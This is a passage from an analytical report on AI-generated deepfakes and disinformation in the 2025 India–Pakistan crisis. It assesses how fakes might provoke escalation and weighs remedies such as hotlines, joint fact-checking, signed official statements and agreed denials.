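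The six errors show a kind of mistake that hoaxers could exploit, because a chatbot's wrong identification can tie a real person to an enemy intelligence service. They do not give an error rate, because the total number of answers is unknown. ISD found that Grok confirmed or rejected some claims only days after they appeared, when the fighting might already have been over. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, but even a better model would have lacked the facts both governments were withholding, such as how many aircraft each had lost.

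### Whether a fake changed a military decision

McClafferty concludes that both governments escalated deliberately. She writes that disinformation could accelerate escalation caused by misunderstanding, but finds that no such escalation occurred. Eight of her interviewees said the volume of contradictory reports had made it hard to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Clary does not describe any strike that resulted from an online fake. Patil goes further, stating that hostilities in cyberspace, which he says include disinformation, did not contribute to the military escalation.

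A false statement that the Pakistani government made under its own name probably did affect the course of the crisis. On the night of 7–8 May, Pakistan apparently sent drones, and possibly missiles, against some fifteen places in India, but its military spokesmen repeatedly denied it. India presented its strikes on Pakistani air defences the next morning as a measured reply. To Pakistanis who had heard that their country had launched nothing, the strikes looked like fresh aggression. Chaudhry's office said India had "lost the plot", and some members of the elite complained in private that Pakistan should have struck back the night before.

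Pakistan's commanders knew what they had launched, so the denial by Chaudhry's office could not have deceived them. It may have added to the public pressure on them to escalate, which they did two nights later. Clary found no images of drone wreckage from those first mornings, but videos and witnesses confirm that Indian air defences were firing heavily, and he considers the attack real. If he is right, the denial did more harm than the fake admission attributed to Chaudhry.

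The claim about Amritsar is harder to interpret. At about 1:45 a.m. Pakistani time on 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that all landed in Indian Punjab, five of them on Amritsar. Clary found no evidence of this. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, or may have misread signs of a coming Indian attack. Clary puts India's strike on the Nur Khan air base at about 2:30. McClafferty puts it at about 2:00 and says India's raids began at 1:10, so on her timing the spokesman could have been giving a garbled report of an attack already under way.

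Both reconstructions record that India apparently intercepted a Pakistani missile near Sirsa, in northern India, at around midnight Indian time, before any Indian strike. They disagree about when India's strikes began, even though both drew on weeks or months of evidence. Clary thinks neither government could have been sure whose turn it was to respond. That uncertainty would have given a commander who wanted to keep fighting a reason to do so.

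Shishir Gupta, an Indian journalist close to Modi's government, reported that on the morning of 10 May a Pakistani officer telephoned the Indian side, worried about an imminent attack on Karachi's port. The call came a day and a half after the false reports of the port's destruction, so the fakes and the call could be linked. But the Indian navy really was manoeuvring in the western Indian Ocean, which would have worried Pakistan regardless of social media, and Pakistani officers knew that the port was still standing.

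The American alarm of 9 May is also unexplained. Vice President JD Vance telephoned Modi that evening, Indian time, because of intelligence that officials have never described in public. Clary suggests it concerned preparations to launch missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces. McClafferty cites a Wall Street Journal report that it concerned an Indian BrahMos launch. Nothing published connects the intelligence with online material.

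Potentially the most dangerous rumour was that India had bombed a nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills, near Pakistan's Sargodha air base. Clary found almost no evidence for it, and one of the videos in circulation came from another conflict. India's air force denied any such strike. The wave of fake reports about leaking radiation that Khan, Raj and Khan recorded came on 12 May, after the fighting had stopped. If it had come on the morning of 10 May, shortly after the strike on Nur Khan, it would have suggested to the public and to foreign governments that India was attacking Pakistan's nuclear forces. Pakistan's generals could have checked the site, but Washington might have taken longer to find out whether the reports were true.

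Apart from the deepfake of Trump threatening Pakistan, the best-known deepfakes of 2025 contained claims of victory or invented admissions of defeat. These are poorly suited to starting a war, because the government whose losses they invent knows the losses did not happen. A forged order to attack, such as the hypothetical clip of the Indian general, would be much more dangerous, but the studies of May 2025 do not describe one.

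The outcome gives some information about the risk. In the earlier invented example, 50 fakes had a 70 percent chance of provoking at least one armed response if they worked independently, but only about 10 percent if the same cautious leaders judged them all. The crisis ended without any known response of that kind, which the two assumptions make likely to different degrees:

likelihood ratio = 0.90 / 0.30 = 3

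This is modest evidence that fakes succeed or fail together, depending on the leaders. The result might have been different with other leaders, or if the same ones had been less patient.

### New deepfakes and old accusations

Fake confessions continued to appear after the ceasefire, now mostly attributed to Indian officers. Official silence helped these fakes, because India did not confirm any fighter losses until about three weeks after the ceasefire. In July 2025, somebody inserted an AI-generated passage into a real speech by India's Chief of Defence Staff, making him appear to admit the loss of seven jets (Chowdhury, 2025, *Video Of CDS Gen Anil Chauhan Admitting 7 Jet Losses To Pakistan*). In August, a day or two after India's air chief claimed that his forces had shot down at least five Pakistani fighters, a fake made him appear to concede the loss of six jets and a Heron drone.

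The Indian government's fact-checkers established that the August video was fake. The Week's *Did India lose 6 jets and a Heron UAV during Operation Sindoor?* (2025) attributes the upload to an X channel that spreads Pakistani propaganda, but this does not establish who runs the channel. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, exposed a similar fake in which India's army chief admitted the loss of six jets and 250 soldiers. It reported that Pakistani users were sharing the video, which likewise does not establish who made it.

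The pattern continued in 2026. Amar Ujala reported that more than 100 accounts with Hindu names were tied to Pakistan's ISI, but outsiders would need login or payment records to test the report. The fact-check of the Praful Bakshi deepfake also did not identify its maker, although the deepfake claimed that India had staged the Kulgam attack, and Pakistani officials had said the same about Pahalgam.

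Pakistan makes similar charges. When the war between the United States and Iran began, false stories spread that Pakistan was hosting American troops, and Pakistani authorities blamed agents from India and Afghanistan. Khan and colleagues say the origin of the stories is still unclear. Pakistan also officially calls armed Baloch separatists "Fitna-al-Hindustan", roughly "India's sedition". Officials who use the name blame India for directing each attack by these groups before anyone has examined the evidence.

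Researchers, too, sometimes attribute disinformation to a country without saying who in it was responsible. Khan and colleagues write that India circulated disinformation before Bangladesh's 2026 election, but they don't specify whether they mean the government, a party or private users. The best-supported accusation of the year was Meta's attribution of a covert network aimed at Pakistanis to the Pakistani military's public relations wing, ISPR. That finding makes it more plausible that ISPR could run such a network against India, but it is not evidence that ISPR made any of the videos of Indian officers.

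## Hotlines, shared verification and other confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that lowers the risk of war by mistake. India and Pakistan adopted theirs before generative AI existed, and none of them mentions forged messages. Officials would still turn to them first if a convincing fake appeared.

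### What India and Pakistan already have

| Measure | What it provides | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Military operations hotline | Direct contact between the two directors general of military operations (DGMOs) | Out of use in 2001–02; carried the 2025 ceasefire |
| Nuclear installations agreement, 1988 | A ban on attacking nuclear sites, and an exchange of lists every 1 January | Never missed |
| Foreign secretaries' hotline, 2004 | Direct contact between the top diplomats | Not used in a crisis up to 2024 |
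| Missile-test agreement, 2005 | At least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | Usually observed |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 2007 | Immediate notice of an accident that could cause fallout or war | No accident has tested it |

Much of this record comes from the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024). The exchange of lists of nuclear installations is the most dependable measure. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that the exchange on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting, was the 35th in a row. The two governments even exchanged lists in January 2002, when India was massing nearly 800,000 troops. But the lists leave out newly built facilities, and McClafferty points out that the agreement's ban on attacks does not cover air bases such as Nur Khan, where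 nuclear-capable aircraft or missiles may be on site or nearby.

The missile-test agreement can help officials interpret a genuine video of a launch, but it does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. India's foreign secretary did not use the hotline to explain, although a prompt call would have been the easiest way to show that the launch was a mistake.

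The accidents agreement comes closest to covering a fake. The *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires a government that has had such an accident to act in ways that make misinterpretation less likely. Either government may use both hotlines to ask for urgent information. Khan and colleagues found that the two countries had no joint means of rebutting the rumours of a radiation leak in Pakistan's Kirana Hills that spread in May 2025. The agreement would have allowed India to ask about the rumours, but it obliges a government to report accidents, not to confirm that none has happened.

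The agreement may also have lapsed. It runs for five years at a time and continues only if both governments agree. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) announced an extension to 2022, and neither government seems to have announced another.

### The hotline on 10 May 2025

At 9:15 a.m. Indian time on 10 May, hours after India had struck Pakistani air bases, Pakistan's director general of military operations rang his Indian counterpart, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai. Ghai did not take the call, reportedly because he was in a meeting. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, then told India's foreign minister that Pakistan would accept a ceasefire, and the minister reportedly replied that the offer had to come through the hotline. Pakistan's foreign minister then used his country's mission in New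 Delhi to request another call. The two officers spoke at 1:15 p.m. In a second call, at 3:35 p.m., they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m., according to a statement by India's foreign secretary published in Dawn.

Six hours and twenty minutes passed between the unanswered call and the agreement, and the delay may have been deliberate. In Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026), General Anil Chauhan, India's defence chief during the crisis, says India wanted to achieve its military aims first and had planned more waves of strikes. Chauhan has reason to portray India as in control, but his account fits what McClafferty's interviewees said, that officers can use the hotline to work out the terms of a ceasefire but only politicians can decide to have one.

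Officers can also use a hotline for threats. On 11 May India sent Pakistan a hotline message alleging breaches of the ceasefire and promising to respond "fiercely and punitively" to any further breaches, according to The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025).

### What has ended past crises

McClafferty's organisation, BASIC, argues that India–Pakistan crises end when each side trusts the other not to force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear war. BASIC lists four supports for this trust: outside mediators, confidence-building measures, stories that let both sides claim success, and the two societies' close familiarity with each other. McClafferty found that all but the last were at work in 2025.

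Outside mediators, usually American, have done the most visible work. In 2008, Condoleezza Rice cleared up the hoax call to Pakistan's president. But mediators can also add confusion. Yusuf and Zeb describe how, later in the same crisis, the visiting US senator John McCain seemed to tell Pakistan that India intended to attack and that Washington could not prevent it. Pakistan responded by threatening immediate retaliation, in a message sent to India through America's top military officer. Neither country can count on the Americans to step in. On 8 May 2025, Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "none of our business", a day before he telephoned Narendra Modi.

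Face-saving stories, the third support, complicate any plan for shared verification. In 2025 India and Pakistan each told its public that it had won, and vagueness about losses made this easier. McClafferty finds no evidence that these stories decided the outcome, and her interviewees worry that they will tempt leaders to go further next time. Even so, a body that immediately corrected every false claim could take away a leader's excuse to stop fighting. Shared verification should therefore focus on claims that could prompt an attack, such as a forged order, and leave exaggerated counts of aircraft losses for later.

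### A channel for suspected deepfakes

In Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, Adan Mirza, a doctoral candidate in Islamabad, proposes a hotline between India and Pakistan for reporting suspected deepfakes. Officials would send a suspect clip to the other side, and joint teams would check it using common technical standards. Mirza would attach the channel to the existing hotlines and perhaps to a body both countries belong to, such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. It would address two of the steps that lead from a fake to an armed response, by making leaders less likely to believe the fake and by speeding up its correction.

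Mirza writes that a fake recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread after the strike on Nur Khan. The main studies of the 2025 crisis do not describe this recording, so it is uncertain how widely it spread. Such a channel would matter most for this kind of fake, because outsiders cannot see whether a commander has given an order.

The channel would depend on the honesty of the side depicted in the fake. India could deny within minutes that its general gave the order, but it would probably do so even if he had. McClafferty reports that each side already fears that the other uses the hotline to deceive. The proposal also has no official sponsor, though the two countries have a place to discuss it. Yousaf (2026) reports in *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* that serving foreign ministry officials from both countries joined retired officers and politicians in Sri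 Lanka in June 2026 to discuss communication in a crisis. A retired diplomat who had attended earlier rounds said the general view was that Modi's government was not ready to move.

### Joint fact-checking

In July 2025, South Asian Voices, a website on the region's security, published a proposal for joint watchdogs that would flag AI-made falsehoods as they spread. Khan and colleagues report calls for shared fact-checking procedures that both countries would follow in a crisis. A finding that both governments endorsed would be hard for either public to dismiss and could discredit a fake within hours.

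However, a joint body would have to rule against the governments sponsoring it. An Indian minister shared the false story about Karachi's port, and an official Pakistani account presented video-game footage as real combat. Pakistani state media claimed that Pakistan had destroyed one of India's S-400 air defence systems. Neither government appears willing to take the steps that Khan and colleagues think are necessary. India would have to admit that its media were a main source of disinformation, and Pakistan would have to put press freedom ahead of surveillance.

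Independent fact-checkers could do part of this work without a treaty, as BOOM did when it exposed the fake confession attributed to Pakistan's military spokesman. Pakistani and Indian fact-checkers could agree to republish each other's findings whenever these go against the publisher's own side. But they would need protection. Alt News, which also exposed fakes in 2025, faced defamation suits and harassment.

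Shared checking of content would also largely avoid the need to reveal secret sources. An analyst can often show that a clip is fake using only the original footage, which is already public, whereas a government may have to reveal an intercepted message or an informant to show who made it. A joint team could therefore be useful if it ruled only on whether material was genuine.

### Authenticated statements and agreed denials

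Governments could sign their official statements with the same kind of cryptographic key that cameras use for provenance records. Each would give the other its public key in peacetime, and anyone could then check that a video of a press briefing came from the ministry. An unsigned briefing would look suspicious. If Pakistan had signed its briefings in 2025, journalists could have quickly rejected the fake confession.

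Signatures would not help expose forged secret documents, because a real leaked order would not carry a public signature either. A signature also proves only who issued a statement, not whether it is true. Pakistan could have signed its denials of the drone attacks of 7–8 May, and they would have been just as misleading.

Agreed denials are meant to counter forged secrets, such as a fake attack order. The two sides would settle in advance who replies to an alarming report, in what words and how quickly. For example, India might promise to answer any query about a supposed attack order within fifteen minutes. This would extend each side's duty under the India-Pakistan nuclear accidents agreement to avoid having its actions misread.

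A denial by itself is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose Pakistani analysts think it equally likely that a recorded order is real or fake. India is certain to deny a fake, and has a 90 percent chance of denying a real order:

likelihood ratio = 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1, or about 53 percent that it is fake

The denial becomes useful when it comes with something that a liar could not easily supply. Suppose the United States, which has its own satellites, reports that it sees no unusual movement at India's missile bases. If the chance of such a report is 80 percent when the order is fake and 20 percent when it is real, the ratio is 4:

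combined odds = 1.1 × 4 ≈ 4.4, or about 82 percent that it is fake

A promise to reply within fifteen minutes also creates a danger. If an Indian duty officer takes forty minutes because nobody can find the general, the delay would seem to confirm the order. The agreed first reply should therefore simply acknowledge that somebody is checking.

### Exposing a fake before it appears

On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American officials announced that Russia was planning to film a staged Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners. They wanted to deny Russia a pretext and prepare the public to disbelieve such a video.

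No video matching the description became a major justification for the war. Russia may have dropped the plan because of the announcement or for other reasons, or it may never have settled on the plan. Russia invaded anyway, which suggests that denying a government its pretext does little once it has decided to attack. Exposing a planned fake might work better against a militant group, which needs the fake to provoke somebody else's army.

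The State Department did not give journalists the evidence they asked for, because releasing it could have exposed the source. Many audiences accepted the American warning once the invasion confirmed the larger prediction. India and Pakistan could expect no such trust from each other. As Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan repeatedly warned that India was about to stage a false flag. A government that often issues such warnings without evidence leads its public to treat the next real attack as staged. A private warning to the other side, or to a mediator, would do less damage if it proved wrong.

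### An independent body to name culprits

*Stateless Attribution* (2017), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, proposed an international consortium to investigate major cyberattacks. Its members would be experts from companies and universities, with no government representatives, and they would publish their evidence and methods for others to review. The same design could be applied to influence operations. Governments deciding whom to blame would then have a finding that came from neither rival.

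In South Asia, the consortium would need data that only platforms and governments hold, and it would work too slowly for a crisis. Citizen Lab took more than three months to produce its findings on PRISONBREAK. India might well reject an outside verdict on a fake video, since it refused a neutral investigation after the Pahalgam attack.

Such a body could still be valuable between crises. Analysts start each new case from a lopsided record of past ones. If the body examined Indian and Pakistani networks by the same standard, including those that companies removed quietly, it would give both governments a fairer basis for assessing the next accusation.

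### Regular reports by AI companies

The regular reports that Brandt wants from AI companies would make it harder for a company to leave out a powerful government, because readers would notice the gap. Khan and colleagues also ask platforms to set up emergency procedures for reviewing claims about battles and casualties, and to publish after each crisis what they removed and which governments had requested removals.

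The emergency procedures would help sooner than published reports. A platform can slow the spread of a fake within an hour if someone who speaks the relevant languages is on duty, while a report published months later would help only to establish who was responsible. Neither measure would cover private WhatsApp messages, and an AI company cannot report on an operator who runs an open-weight model.

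### Provenance standards and the other nuclear powers

In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on AI and international security. Its proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, joint exercises, provenance records and watermarks among the measures that states and companies could adopt. If rival states used the same standards for provenance records and watermarks, each could check the other's official images with its own software.

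Because these marks can be removed or forged, an agreement on how to interpret them would be more useful. The two sides could agree that an AI mark is a reason to ask for the original, and that a missing mark is not evidence either way. They could practice this in a joint exercise, which would cost little and reveal no secrets. Retired officers could begin such exercises before the governments were ready to take part.

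The other nuclear rivals offer some precedents but no model for dealing with fakes. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has carried written messages, not voices, since it opened in 1963, partly to avoid misunderstandings. In November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up military channels to defuse problems. A UN General Assembly resolution adopted the next month concerns the risks of building AI into nuclear command systems, which differ from the risk of a forgery reaching the systems' operators. The UN's Global Principles for Information Integrity address hate speech and disinformation in general, including the advertising incentives behind them.

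### A cloned voice on the hotline

Hotlines are also targets for impersonators. Yusuf and Zeb blame the 2008 hoax on a lack of trust in direct channels and the absence of set procedures for using them. That caller mimicked a minister over an ordinary telephone, but a caller today could hold a conversation in a clone of the real minister's voice. A dedicated military line is much harder to break into than a president's switchboard, but if the line is busy or unanswered, staff under pressure may accept a call that arrives some other way.

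Written messages prevent an impostor from using a persuasive voice. Codes exchanged in person beforehand would let each side check the other's identity, and a rule that the recipient always calls back on a known number would defeat most impostors. But the callback has to be part of an agreed procedure, because in 2008 India's own checking call seems to have supplied the caller ID that misled Pakistan.

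### Rules against disinformation as censorship

Several of these proposals would give governments a say in what counts as false. Pakistan's parliament took under fifteen minutes to pass its 2025 cybercrime amendment, which created an authority to block unlawful content and extended defamation protection to the armed forces. Khan and colleagues found that pro-government accounts spread unverified claims of military victory without facing charges, while the authorities arrested two human rights lawyers over their tweets.

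India temporarily blocked The Wire, an Indian news site, after it reported a Pakistani claim to have shot down an Indian jet. India had lost aircraft, so the block suppressed a report that was closer to the truth than the official silence. A shared watchdog controlled by the two governments might have suppressed it too, with both their approval. The watchdog would be safer if it could only publish its findings and evidence, not remove content.

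### A launch order on a tense night

Suppose militants killed dozens of people in an Indian city two days ago, and Delhi has promised revenge. At 1 a.m. Pakistani time, a recording starts spreading on WhatsApp. In it, the voice of a real Indian general orders a missile unit to fire on a Pakistani air base at 1:30. Somebody made it with an open-weight model, so it has no watermark, and there is no original recording for analysts to find.

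| Time | With existing channels | With the proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1:08 | The recording reaches Pakistan's military headquarters | The same |
| 1:12 | Pakistan's DGMO calls; an Indian duty officer goes to find Ghai's successor | Pakistan sends the recording over a written line; India acknowledges it with an agreed code |
| 1:20 | Pakistan moves missile launchers out of their garrisons as a precaution | India replies that no such order exists |
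| 1:25 | India detects the launchers and raises its own alert | Washington reports no unusual movement at Indian bases |
| 1:30 | No missile comes, but both countries are now on alert | No missile comes, and Pakistan may have kept its launchers in place |

The forged deadline gives Pakistan a reason to act before anyone can check the recording, but once the deadline passes without an attack, the recording is exposed as fake. Pakistan's leaders could wait, as they did in 2019 when they put off their response to the Balakot strike until daylight. Waiting is harder when the supposed target is a base that might hold nuclear weapons. With existing channels, the more lasting danger is that both countries are on alert, because by 1:30 each has real evidence that the other is preparing for war.

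Most of the proposals would not help in these thirty minutes. Official signatures and provenance marks do not apply to a secret order, fact-checkers have no original to compare, platforms could not see the private messages, and an attribution body would report months later. Nearly all the help comes from the written line and the American report, and both depend on somebody answering at one in the morning.

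The earlier invented figures for a fake that names its own culprit show how much depends on this. In a crisis, such a fake had a 0.03 chance of leading to an armed response. Suppose that a prompt answer lowers the chance that leaders believe the recording from 0.5 to 0.3, and the chance that correction comes too late from 0.6 to 0.3. Suppose also that silence looks like guilt and raises belief to 0.7:

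answered: 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.009, or about 1 in 111

unanswered: 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.042, or about 1 in 24

If India answers half the time, the average risk is about 0.026, only slightly lower than without a hotline. If it answers on fewer than about 36 percent of such nights, the hotline makes war more likely.
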